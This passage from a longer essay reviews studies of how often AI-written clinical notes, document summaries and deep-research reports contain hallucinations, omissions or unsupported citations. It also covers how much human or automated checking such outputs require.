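Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) ran the largest study of errors in AI-written visit notes, *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*. They used GPT-4 to write 450 notes from transcripts of mock primary care consultations, and two doctors compared each note with its transcript. The doctors marked a sentence in the note as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. A senior clinician settled disagreements. An error was "major" if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

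The best-known results are a hallucination rate of 1.47%, measured over sentences in the notes, and an omission rate of 3.45%, measured over sentences in the transcripts. The different denominators mean the two rates can't be compared directly. Dividing the number of each type of error by the number of notes makes them easier to compare.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences the doctors checked | 12,999 | 49,590 |
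| Share marked as errors | 1.47% | 3.45% |
| Errors per note | 0.4 | 3.8 |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

Omissions were about nine times as common as hallucinations, and major omissions were more than three times as common as major hallucinations. Some omitted sentences may repeat the same fact, which would exaggerate the gap. Checking for omissions also meant reading almost four times as many sentences as checking for hallucinations.

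The rates are averages over 18 experiments, most of them with different prompts or ways of producing the note. One early prompt led to 61 major omissions in 25 notes. A later version, whose instructions included always recording whether the patient had drug allergies, led to none. Major hallucinations rose from 4 with a structured prompt to 25 when the model was asked to extract a list of facts before writing the note. Asgari and colleagues worked for Tortus AI, whose product writes such notes, and they improved and tested their prompts on the same consultations, so error rates might be higher on new ones. Other studies have found much higher error rates. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for research on medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

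### Errors in AI summaries of hospital stays

*Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* (2025) compares AI-written and physician-written summaries of 100 hospital stays at the University of California, San Francisco. Twenty-two physicians rated the summaries without knowing which were written by AI. The AI summaries averaged 2.91 errors each and the physicians' summaries 1.82. On a scale of potential harm from 0 to 7, the AI summaries averaged 0.84 and the physicians' 0.36. Six errors by the AI and five by physicians could have caused permanent harm.

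The AI summaries had 60% more errors but received almost the same score for overall quality (3.67 out of 5, against 3.77). Reviewers found them more concise and coherent but less comprehensive. A doctor therefore can't tell much about how many errors a summary contains from how good it seems.

The analysis dates from July 2024, but a later comparison found a similar pattern. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital rated 292 pairs of summaries in April 2025. The AI summaries were about as correct as the physicians' but less complete. Both reviewers trusted 85.3% of the AI summaries and 95.5% of the physicians'.

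Omissions outnumber hallucinations by much more in some studies than in others. Lin and colleagues cite a study of 147 AI chart summaries in which clinicians found 46 omissions and only five hallucinations. They also cite a study of emergency department summaries by GPT-4, in which 47% of the summaries contained omissions and 42% contained hallucinations.

### How long do clinicians spend on review?

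For short notes, correcting a draft takes less time than writing from scratch. *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care* timed notes for 68 orthopaedic patients. Physicians averaged 81 seconds to document a visit themselves and 55 seconds to edit the AI version, a ratio of 0.68. In *Streamlining Ophthalmic Documentation With Anonymized, Fine-Tuned Language Models*, four physicians averaged 54 seconds to correct an AI-written eye-clinic summary. The researchers estimated that the human-written version took 110 seconds to type, a ratio of 0.50, but they didn't count the time spent thinking about what to write.

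These ratios include the time spent correcting errors as well as finding them, so they should overstate the time needed for checking alone. But nobody confirmed that the physicians had found every error. The fastest correction in the eye-clinic study took 0.77 seconds, which is too short to read even the shortest draft (125 characters, or about 20 words), unless the timer started late. Longer notes can take much longer to edit. *For the record*, a review of research on AI scribes, reports a mean of 4.5 minutes per draft in simulations and notes that few studies measure editing.

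Summaries of records have saved little time so far. *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* followed 17 clinicians before and after they got a summarising tool. Their time reviewing the record fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds per visit to 3 minutes 4 seconds, a difference that could easily be chance. Review time rose for six of them. *Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* tested summaries designed to be easy to verify, and found no statistically significant gain in how fast physicians answered questions about patients. Some physicians ignored the summaries after noticing what they took to be small inaccuracies. Perhaps finding one mistake makes a reader doubt the rest of the summary, and the safest way to check it is to go back to the record.

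Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes research on 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing AI replies than they would need to write their own. They compared AI replies with real ones, so they seem to have inferred this from the texts rather than timed the doctors.

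The amount of editing doesn't show how good a draft was. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, physicians changed 31.5% of the AI-written text and 44.8% of the physician-written text when asked to bring both up to the same standard. The AI drafts may have been better, or their faults may have been harder to notice.

### How VeriFact checks each statement

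*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates checking whether a patient's record supports a summary of their hospital stay. It splits the summary into whole sentences or single claims and retrieves up to 50 relevant statements from the record for each. A language model then marks each sentence or claim as supported, not supported or not addressed, and gives a reason.

In one example, a summary stated that a patient needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. VeriFact retrieved nursing notes that gave a procedure as the reason, so it marked the statement as not supported. A word search would have confirmed that the patient had a breathing tube but missed the error about why.

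To test the system, 25 clinicians judged 13,290 statements about 100 intensive care patients, taken from both AI-written and human-written summaries. Three clinicians judged each statement, which took 1,618 hours in total, or about 2.4 minutes per verdict. At that pace, one person would need about 73 minutes to check the 30 claims in the paper's one-paragraph example summary. A doctor who knows the patient would write the summary in less time. However, intensive care records are long, and researchers label statements more methodically than a busy doctor would.

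The clinicians' majority verdicts, with further review of the disputed ones, served as the standard. These are the results for AI-written summaries:

| | VeriFact's agreement with the standard | Clinicians' agreement with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 92.7% | 84.7% |
| Single claims | 88.8% | 88.5% |

Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact is better at this than the average clinician. But the comparison favors VeriFact, because a majority verdict contains fewer mistakes than one clinician's. If each clinician matches the standard 94% of the time, errs independently and chooses between only two verdicts, two clinicians will agree 0.94² + 0.06², or about 89%, of the time. The average clinician may therefore do better than VeriFact on single claims. For sentences, the same calculation puts the average clinician's match with the standard at about 92%, roughly level with VeriFact.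 The comparison also favors VeriFact because its figures are its best results from many settings.

Most statements in the AI summaries were supported, but clinicians agreed much less often on errors. Among individual claims that at least one clinician marked as not supported, agreement was only 34%. When three people split two to one, only one of the three possible pairs agrees, which gives 33% agreement. So all three clinicians probably seldom agreed that a claim was unsupported.

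VeriFact also treats the record as true, so it accepts a mistake copied from an old note. It doesn't test for omissions, so it could flag Mr Hale's dose and the fluid around his lung, but not the missing allergy.

### Can a machine find what is missing?

Fox and colleagues tested whether AI judges notice omissions in visit notes. They took notes that matched their transcripts and made flawed copies, removing a fact from 293 and adding or changing one in 202. They then tried eight ways of asking a model to judge the notes. The judges ranked the flawed copy below the original 79–94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50–63% of the time when one was missing, compared with 50% for guessing.

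The results improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 25% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 3% of the complete ones, while a second caught 37% and wrongly flagged 6%. If half of a clinic's notes have an omission, about 40% of the notes the second version doesn't flag will have one. Most of the judges ran on settings that gave them no room to reason, so better results may be possible. Fox and colleagues are from Composo, a company that runs its own AI evaluation product.

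A hospital record is long compared with a transcript, and most of it doesn't belong in a summary. Lin and colleagues' system therefore learns from old summaries which kinds of sentences clinicians tended to include. For a new patient, it picks the 100 sentences most likely to matter, and a language model checks whether the AI summary covers them. This takes less than 20 seconds and costs at most 13 cents.

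Two clinicians reviewed the system's top ten suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one of them accepted 141 of the 250 suggestions as meaningful omissions, but both accepted only 71. The average summary therefore had 5.6 confirmed omissions if one clinician's acceptance is enough, or 2.8 if both must agree. Deciding whether a summary is complete is partly a judgement check, since competent doctors disagree about what belongs in it. The clinicians may also have accepted too many suggestions, because the study didn't test whether they would reject sentences that the summaries already covered.

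Nobody knows how many omissions the system missed, because the researchers could not afford to have clinicians read entire records. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026) limited its clinician review to 24 pairs of summaries for the same reason.

Flags like these may help a human reviewer. In a small trial for *CARE* (2026), another omission detector, three clinicians reviewed summaries with and without flags. The share of omissions found was higher with flags, although this count included omissions that only the software had flagged. Each clinician also personally found more omissions with flags than without. All three co-wrote the paper, so this is only preliminary evidence.

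### What clinicians miss in AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted factual errors and harmful omissions in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and asked primary care doctors to review them. According to the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates, and 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. They caught omissions about as often as factual errors. This differs from the pattern in AI judges, but a short reply to a patient is much easier to hold in mind than a hospital record.

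Doctors in a simulation may be less careful than with real patients, since nobody gets hurt if they miss something. They also don't know the patients, and the researchers decide which errors to plant and how obvious to make them. These differences could make the miss rate look too high. But planted errors are often more common than real ones. If reviewers look less carefully when they expect few errors, as the AI reviewer in Lijo's test did, their miss rate may be higher in daily work.

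The outcome was better in a study whose errors were not planted. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which described a splint and a dressing the patient never received. Five of the six physicians who worked from that draft removed the false statement, and the least experienced left it in, but one false statement is too few to estimate a miss rate. The audit also found six omissions. When the same physicians wrote notes for those patients by hand, they left out the same items 58% of the time, so the items may not have mattered much.

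### Who has the least left to check?

For a clinician who was present, checking a note is clearly less work than writing one, although the ratios of 0.50 to 0.68 for short notes are far from Christiano's "much, much easier". Hospitals can extend this advantage to discharge summaries by giving the draft to the doctors who treated the patient. Stanford did this by sending ward physicians a new draft every morning. The physicians used AI-written text in 57% of 384 discharges, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026).

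Checking a summary takes nearly as much work as writing one if the doctor doesn't know the patient and must be sure that nothing important is missing. Few doctors seem to work to that standard. Physicians' own summaries in the San Francisco study had almost two errors each, and the next doctor presumably relies on such summaries without rereading the record. If that risk is acceptable, a doctor only needs to check an AI summary until it is about as safe as a physician's, which takes less time than ruling out every omission.

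Software can already do much of the work of checking whether a patient's record supports the statements in a summary, at close to a clinician's level on VeriFact's test. It is better at suggesting where to look for omissions than at confirming that a summary is complete. The doctor taking over Mr Hale's care could use such a tool to find the penicillin note within seconds, but if it flagged nothing, they would still need to ask him about allergies.

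## Summaries of long documents: how is faithfulness to the source checked?

A summary of a long report or book saves people from reading the source, but a full check may require reading it, as with patients' records. A summary is faithful if the source supports everything in it. To test this, the checker splits the summary into claims, finds the relevant passages for each one, and marks the claim as supported, contradicted or not found. The checker then looks for what the summary leaves out.

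Suppose an AI system summarises a 200-page report on a bridge collapse. The summary states that an inspector found cracks in March, and page 41 supports this. It adds that the council ignored his warning, but this contradicts page 44, according to which the council ordered a second inspection. It also puts the cost of repairs at £2 million, which the checker can't find in the report. The figure may still be true, since the model may have learned it in training or the checker may have missed the page.

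Finally, the summary states that the report never mentions the builder's earlier failures. A checker would have to read all 200 pages to confirm this, although a single passage could refute it. Searching for the builder's name would miss a sentence about "the firm responsible for the Ashby footbridge".

### Why the length of the source matters

The table shows how the source's length affects the checking time. It assumes that a page takes 1.2 minutes to read, that writing the summary then takes an hour, and that checking each of the summary's 18 claims against the page it cites takes two minutes.

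| | 20-page source | 200-page source |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the source and writing the summary | 84 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Checking the 18 claims | 36 minutes (ratio 0.43) | 36 minutes (ratio 0.12) |
| Checking the 18 claims and reading the whole source | 60 minutes (ratio 0.71) | 276 minutes (ratio 0.92) |

If every claim in a summary is tied to one passage, a longer source lowers the checking ratio, because the summary takes longer to produce but no longer to check. If the summary also makes claims about the whole source, or if the checker has to look for omissions, the checker has to read the whole source, and the ratio moves towards 1 as the source gets longer. One reading is enough to check all of these claims and look for omissions, so the first such claim adds almost all of the extra time.

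Splitting a summary into claims is tedious, but people who judge it as a whole tend to overlook single errors. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) studied four collections of summaries that people had marked as faithful or unfaithful. One false sentence should make a summary unfaithful, but in two of the collections people's marks clearly matched the average quality of the sentences better than they matched this rule. The results for the other two were mixed. They then picked out summaries that people had marked as faithful even though five AI models had all flagged at least one sentence. A person compared 78 of those sentences with the source and found 61 unfaithful.

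### FABLES: readers who already knew the books

*FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), the fullest human check of book summaries, avoided most of the reading time by hiring 14 people who had already read at least one of 26 recent books, almost all of them novels. Famous books would have been a poor test because models have probably seen summaries of them in training. Five models summarised the books, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 claims. The readers judged whether each claim was faithful to the book and quoted evidence from it where they could.

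| Model | Faithful | Partly supported | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 16% | 5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 12% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 72% | 13% | 11% |
| Mixtral | 69% | 17% | 11% |

The readers couldn't verify the remaining claims. At most five of the 130 summaries were faithful throughout. For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed with the first on 91% of them (kappa = 0.62).

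Each reader was paid $200 to check the five summaries of a book, which took about 11 hours on average. The readers already knew the book, and they still needed 2.2 hours per summary, at $40 each, or more than five minutes per claim. The average book would take about six hours to read, so someone who hadn't read it would need over eight hours to check one summary. Someone who had just read the book could probably write 450 words about it in less than 2.2 hours, which would put the checking ratio above 1. But the readers also had to explain their verdicts and copy out quotations, which an ordinary checker could skip.

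Most of the unfaithful claims that Kim and colleagues analysed concerned events (32%) or the state of a character or relationship (39%). About half could only be refuted indirectly. For example, one summary claimed that a character's father was pressuring him to join the family business. The reader rejected this because the father bribes people to get his son, Roman, his dream job. A search for "family business" might not find that part of the plot. Other claims were about the whole book, such as its themes or style, and one reader remarked that "an accurate citation would be the whole book".

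The readers also complained of omissions in 52% of Claude 3 Opus's summaries and in 65–85% of the other models'. At least a fifth of Claude 3 Opus's summaries gave too much weight to the ending. Some of the other models used material from the pages after the story. One summary presented the digital age as a theme of a book that isn't set in the modern world, apparently because the book listed the author's social media accounts at the end.

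### Why automated checkers failed on FABLES

Kim and colleagues then had AI models judge 723 of the claims, 69 of which the readers had marked unfaithful. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unfaithful claims that a model flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A model that flagged every claim would score 0.17.

| Model | What it received with each claim | F1 on unfaithful claims |
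|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | Nothing | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Five passages found by word search | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The quotations chosen by the readers | 0.26 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | The whole book | 0.39 |
| Claude 3 Opus | The whole book | 0.58 |

Even giving the model the readers' own quotations helped little. The quotations were often too short to settle a claim, and might say "he" where the claim named a character, which was clear only to someone who had read the rest of the book. Giving the model the whole book worked better, but its F1 score was still 0.58, which could mean, for example, that it found 58% of the false claims and that 42% of the claims it flagged as false were accurate. Claude 3 Opus also caught none of the false claims in its own summaries, although there were very few.

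A second test made it harder to succeed by guessing. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) introduced NoCha, in which a model reads a recent novel and judges two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false. The model gets credit only if it judges both correctly, so guessing scores 25%. Human readers found this easy, but the best of the ten models, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Models did much better on pairs that could be settled from a single sentence of the novel.

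### How much better are newer models?

All of these models are more than two years old, and current ones are probably better at both summarising and checking. But *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025) still found frequent hallucinations in book-length summaries by every model it tested, including GPT-4o. Sentences unrelated to any key fact were especially unreliable, so a checker with little time could start with those.

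The most recent comparison, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), tested human-written summaries against those of five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on five collections of texts, one of which contained very long documents. People who didn't know who or what had written each summary ranked the human one higher 66–90% of the time, depending on the model and the collection. On five-point scales, human summaries scored 0.17–0.51 points higher for faithfulness and informativeness, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored higher for coherence.

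These are overall ratings, so they can't be compared with the percentages in FABLES. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that such ratings miss individual errors. The ratings do show that the newer models' summaries were still less faithful than those by human writers.

Models may also rely on memory when they summarise well-known texts. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) compared book summaries that GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote from the full text with ones they wrote from memory. AI judges usually preferred the summaries written from the text, but for some books, such as *Hamlet* and *Ulysses*, those written from memory often did better. A good summary of a famous book is therefore weak evidence that the same model will summarise a new report well.

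### Conclusions broader than the source

Some unfaithful claims are easy to miss even when the source passage is easy to find. One study of a diabetes drug, dulaglutide, found that weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The drug, disease and result all match the passage, so a checker has to compare the wording closely to notice that the summary leaves out the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo, and adds a claim about safety.

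Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, looked for this fault in 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They counted a conclusion as generalised if it did at least one of three things:

- It applied to a whole group without saying how many or which members ("parental warmth is protective").
- It described a result in the present tense.
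- It recommended an action.

Such a conclusion appeared in 20% of 100 medical abstracts and in 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt told ChatGPT-4o not to introduce any inaccuracies, the share rose to 80%. Summaries by Claude models stayed much closer to the originals. The share for Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 31% with a simple request and 24% with the request for accuracy.

AI summaries of long texts also overgeneralise. For 100 full-length medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were almost five times as high in summaries by the GPT-4 models and DeepSeek as in summaries written by experts for a medical journal's digest.

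The criteria are strict. Even changing "was associated with" to "is associated with" counts as a fault, though many readers wouldn't call it an error. The percentages therefore overstate how often a summary would mislead a doctor. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, and Liu and colleagues didn't measure this fault separately, so it is unclear how common it still is. Human summaries were more faithful than AI ones, which at least gives no reason to assume that the fault has disappeared.

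### The Australian regulator's trial

Poor summaries can also take more time than they save. In early 2024, Amazon ran a trial for the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and financial services. Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance* describes how the model Llama2-70B summarised five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry into audit and consultancy firms. Its instructions were to focus on mentions of ASIC, recommendations and calls for more regulation, and to give page references and context.

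Assessors who didn't know which summaries were AI-written gave the human ones 81% and the AI ones 47%, according to interest.co.nz. Three of the five assessors guessed they were reading AI text, which may have affected their scores, according to the blog jmason.ie (2024). Their main complaint was that the model missed nuance and context. FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster* quotes a comment that the AI output "wasn't misleading" but failed to capture the points made in the submissions. Checking each claim against its page would not reveal this kind of failure.

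Riotact (2024) quotes the report's finding that the AI summaries could create more work, because staff would need to check the facts or because the original document presented them better. The assessors expected this, but there are no timings to support it.

The trial covered only five documents and used a model that was already weak by the standards of 2024. Information Age's *Humans outperform AI in Australian govt trial* reports that ASIC expected later models to do better. The scores are therefore weak evidence about current systems. The assessors' complaint is less dated, since readers in Liu and colleagues' study still found human summaries more informative two years later.

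### Where hallucination rates come from

Developers can't pay people to read thousands of documents every time they release a model, so they use automated scores. The best-known ranking comes from the AI company Vectara, which gives each model the same articles and the same request for a summary. A separate detection model then compares each summary with its article and scores the summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that do.

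Vectara replaced its 1,000 articles with more than 7,700, many of them longer and harder, because the models' scores had bunched together at the top of the ranking, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara’s Hallucination Leaderboard*. On the new set, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6% and the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had a rate of 3.3%, according to AI CERTs' *Generative AI Hallucination Tracker Reaches New Milestone*. Part of such a gap may come from background information that is true but not in the article, which Liu and colleagues point out is counted as hallucination by checks against the source alone.

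These rates are per summary, whereas the rates in FABLES are per claim. If a summary has 20 claims and one false claim fails it, an error rate of 0.7% per claim produces a hallucination rate of about 13%.

The detector makes mistakes too. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), a paper about the ranking, introduces a replacement called FaithJudge because of the limits of existing detectors. In FaithJudge, an AI judge evaluates a new summary after seeing several others of the same article in which people have marked the hallucinations.

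Google's FACTS Grounding tests models on tasks that include summaries, answers to questions and rewrites, based on documents of up to 32,000 tokens (roughly 24,000 words). In the second version, described in *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each judge whether the document supports every claim in a response. A model's score is the share of its responses that each judge accepts, averaged across the two judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%. The leader on the first version scored 83.6%, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), but the judges were different, so the drop doesn't mean that models got worse.

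Cheng and colleagues tested the judges on 320 responses that people had rated. Their published figures imply the following error rates:

| Judge | False passes (share of unsupported responses accepted) | False alarms (share of supported responses rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 32% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% | 17% |

With these error rates, a model whose responses were all faithful would score only about 78%, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses may be faithful much more often than 74.2% of the time. But the rates can't hold for every model, because they also imply that a model with no faithful responses would score about 42%, and o4-mini scored 29%. Some of o4-mini's responses may have failed because the judges also reject answers that are too vague.

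That rule exists because a model could otherwise get a good score by saying very little. One rejected answer was that a company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue", when the user had asked for the reasons. The rule catches evasive answers, but a response can address the request and still leave out an important exception or give a minor point too much space. This can happen even when the hallucination rate is low. In FABLES, only 2% of Claude 3 Opus's claims were unfaithful, but readers found omissions in about half of its summaries.

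### If 30 claims are correct, how many others could be wrong?

Someone with many summaries from the same system can check a random sample of the claims. If a share p of all claims is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For n = 30, the rule gives 10% (the exact figure is 9.5%), so after 30 correct claims in a row, up to about one claim in ten could still be wrong. Checking 30 claims takes an hour at two minutes per claim, and 2.7 hours at the pace of the readers in FABLES. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 300 correct claims, which take ten times as long to check. If one of the 30 claims is wrong, the bound rises to about 15%.

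In FABLES, 31% of the claims in Mixtral's summaries were less than fully faithful, compared with 9% for Claude 3 Opus. If a reader checked 30 random claims from a model's summaries and found them all faithful, that would be enough to rule out a rate as high as Mixtral's. It wouldn't rule out Claude 3 Opus's rate, because at that rate all 30 claims would still be faithful about 6% of the time.

The calculation is a little different for a single summary because it has a limited number of claims. If a summary has 40 claims and a checker picks 30 at random and finds them all correct, the checker can be 95% confident that no more than two of the other ten are wrong. The sample has to be random, because a checker who picks the claims with page references will probably overestimate the summary's accuracy.

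### How much of the source does the checker have to read?

Checking a summary's claims takes less work than writing the summary when the claims cite a page, and the difference grows with the length of the source. A user can make checking easier by asking for a page reference with every claim and no claims about the document as a whole. The reader can then quickly check whether the source supports each claim, but still has to accept the risk that the summary omits something.

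Someone who has to answer for a summary's completeness can't accept that risk, so for a long source the checking ratio gets close to 1. This is the strongest support so far for Yuvaraj's position, although it is based on reading speeds, not timed checks. It applies less to people who already know the source, such as the person who wrote the bridge report.

Automated judges can already check thousands of summaries that nobody would otherwise check, which is enough to compare models roughly. They are less useful for approving a particular summary. In Cheng and colleagues' test, 2025 models acting as judges accepted between a third and a half of the unsupported responses, on documents much shorter than a book. Newer judges may do better, but anyone relying on one needs its error rates on documents about as long as the one being summarized.

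## Research reports and literature reviews: what does checking claim by claim require?

Unlike a summary, which has one source, a research report draws on many, and its author has to find them first. AI companies now offer "deep research" agents that run a series of web searches, read what they find and write a long report with links to the sources. Fully checking such a report takes much more than opening the links, even though they make it look easy to check.

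### One sentence with two citations

Suppose a firm is considering closing on Fridays, and an agent writes in a report for it that "a four-day week reduces sick leave by a third [1] without lowering output [2]". The sources are papers by Larsen and Okoye (both invented for this example).

The checker starts by searching for the two titles to see whether the papers exist, then compares the authors, year and journal with the published record. A reference can be partly real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education papers, describes one with a real title and the right conference but entirely wrong authors.

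The next step is to check whether the papers support the claim. Larsen's paper reports a fall of a third, but only among staff who answered a survey after six months. Okoye only asked managers whether output had fallen, and most said no. The two also studied different firms, so neither paper supports the word "without", which implies that both things happened at the same firms.

The checker must then decide whether the papers are sound. Larsen's firms volunteered for the trial, and the paper has no comparison group. If sick leave fell everywhere that year, the free Fridays may have had no effect. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source's age, design and participants must also suit the reader's purpose.

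Finally, the checker checks that no important contrary study is missing. A large trial that found no effect on sick leave would undermine the sentence, but neither paper will cite it if it came out later. The trial may also not use the phrase "four-day week". The checker has to think of other search terms, try them in several databases and go through the results, which is the search a careful author would already have done.

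Such a search can take a lot of work. To update an earlier review in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) and their team screened 5,094 database records, read 52 reports in full, and found 18 new studies. At 30 seconds a record, the screening alone would take one person over 42 hours, and at least two people did it independently. The team still couldn't get some Chinese papers.

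The table shows how checking time rises for a report that cites 40 papers. The times are assumptions. Producing the report by hand would take 60 hours: 20 for searching, 27 for reading and assessing the papers, and 13 for writing.

| Check | Time per paper | Time for the report | Checking ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The paper exists | 1 minute | 40 minutes | 0.01 |
| Its details are right | 1 minute | 40 minutes | 0.02 |
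| It supports the claim | 10 minutes | 6 hours 40 minutes | 0.13 |
| It is sound | 30 minutes | 20 hours | 0.47 |
| No important study is missing | – | 20 hours | 0.80 |

Searching for missing studies takes about as long for one sentence as for a whole report on the same question, so a reader who needs to be sure of a single sentence might spend 20 hours checking it.

### How often do the sources support the text?

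*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023), the first large test, predates deep research agents. It put 1,450 questions to each of four search engines that answer in prose with citations, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, the cited pages fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Judging an answer took about four minutes, including rating its fluency and usefulness. The engine with the most accurate citations, Bing Chat, was rated least useful, partly because it copied passages that didn't answer the question. With only four engines, this pattern could be a coincidence.

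SourceCheckup is a tool that automatically checks whether the sources cited in a medical answer exist and, separately, whether they support it. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes the tool's first version, which tested five models on 1,200 questions and compared over 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models often gave web addresses that didn't work, but the fifth, which searched the web before answering, didn't have this problem. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that even when models searched the web and their links worked, the sources didn't always fully support the answer.

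In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) audited deep research agents using 303 questions, 168 of them on debated subjects. GPT-5 split each report into statements and judged which of the listed sources supported each one. The published results are as of August 2025.

| Agent | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | Citations that support their statement |
|---|---|---|
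| GPT-5 | 12.5% | 79.1% |
| Gemini | 53.6% | 50.3% |
| YouChat | 74.6% | 72.3% |
| Copilot | 90.2% | 62.1% |
| Perplexity | 97.5% | 58.0% |

GPT-5's reports averaged 142 statements and about 200 citations. At these rates, a typical report contained about 15 relevant statements without support and about 40 wrong citations, and the reader had no way of telling which ones they were.

The figures are rough. When two people repeated 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand, their verdicts correlated with the judge's at only 0.62. GPT-5 also judged its own reports, and Lu and colleagues found that models are more likely to accept mistakes they would have made themselves. Perplexity's two figures are hard to reconcile. Its reports had on average about seven relevant statements and six citations. Almost none of the relevant statements had any support, so if 58% of the citations were accurate, most of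 the accurate ones must belong to statements that the judge considered irrelevant. The paper also gives two values for Gemini's citation accuracy, 50.3% in its table and 40.3% in its text.

Later audits also find that broken links are a smaller problem than links to pages that don't support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* compared 14 models in May 2026. The models consistently linked to working, relevant pages, but those pages supported the stated facts much less reliably. This got worse when the models searched more, so a longer list of sources can mean more work for the checker and more errors to find.

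Scores also depend on how researchers measure them. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with web search. It also cites a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real requests to Perplexity, in which the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

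### How long does a claim take?

The best timing data come from *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026). Two specialists in language technology each audited 20 complete research runs, checking the agents' claims and their actions, such as searches. The runs contained about 8,800 claims and actions in total, and each specialist needed 25–50 hours, or 10–20 seconds per item. An average run had 286 claims and 155 actions and took 1¼ to 2½ hours to audit. Agreement between the specialists was high (kappa = 0.83).

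This is far quicker than the 2.4 minutes per verdict in the VeriFact study of hospital records. The specialists had the web pages in front of them and read the whole run first, so they didn't have to find each source separately. Also, some items were actions, which may be quicker to judge than claims. An ordinary reader who has to open each link and find the right passage would probably need longer.

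Researchers can also save time by checking claims against something shorter than the source. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), annotators compared sentences in a report with one-page notes written by helper agents, so they didn't need to open the web pages. This shows whether the agent that wrote the report followed the notes, but a sentence still passes if it repeats a helper's misreading of a web page.

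### How often do human authors misquote their sources?

Published authors also get citations wrong, nearly as often as an agent that gets a fifth of them wrong. Baethge and Jergas combined 46 studies that checked 32,074 quotations in the medical literature. They define a quotation as any claim that a text attributes to a source, whether or not it uses the source's words. They estimate that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong. In one serious error, a paper stated that people with Korsakoff's syndrome keep their immediate memory span, and cited sources that didn't mention the syndrome. In a minor one, a paper reported "42 abscesses in 40 patients" as 42 patients.

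The quotations date from 1984 to 2022, so AI can have had little to do with the errors. Authors also show no sign of quoting more accurately over time. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a higher error rate, 25.4%, but the rate for the same older studies is 17.0% under the new way of counting quotations.

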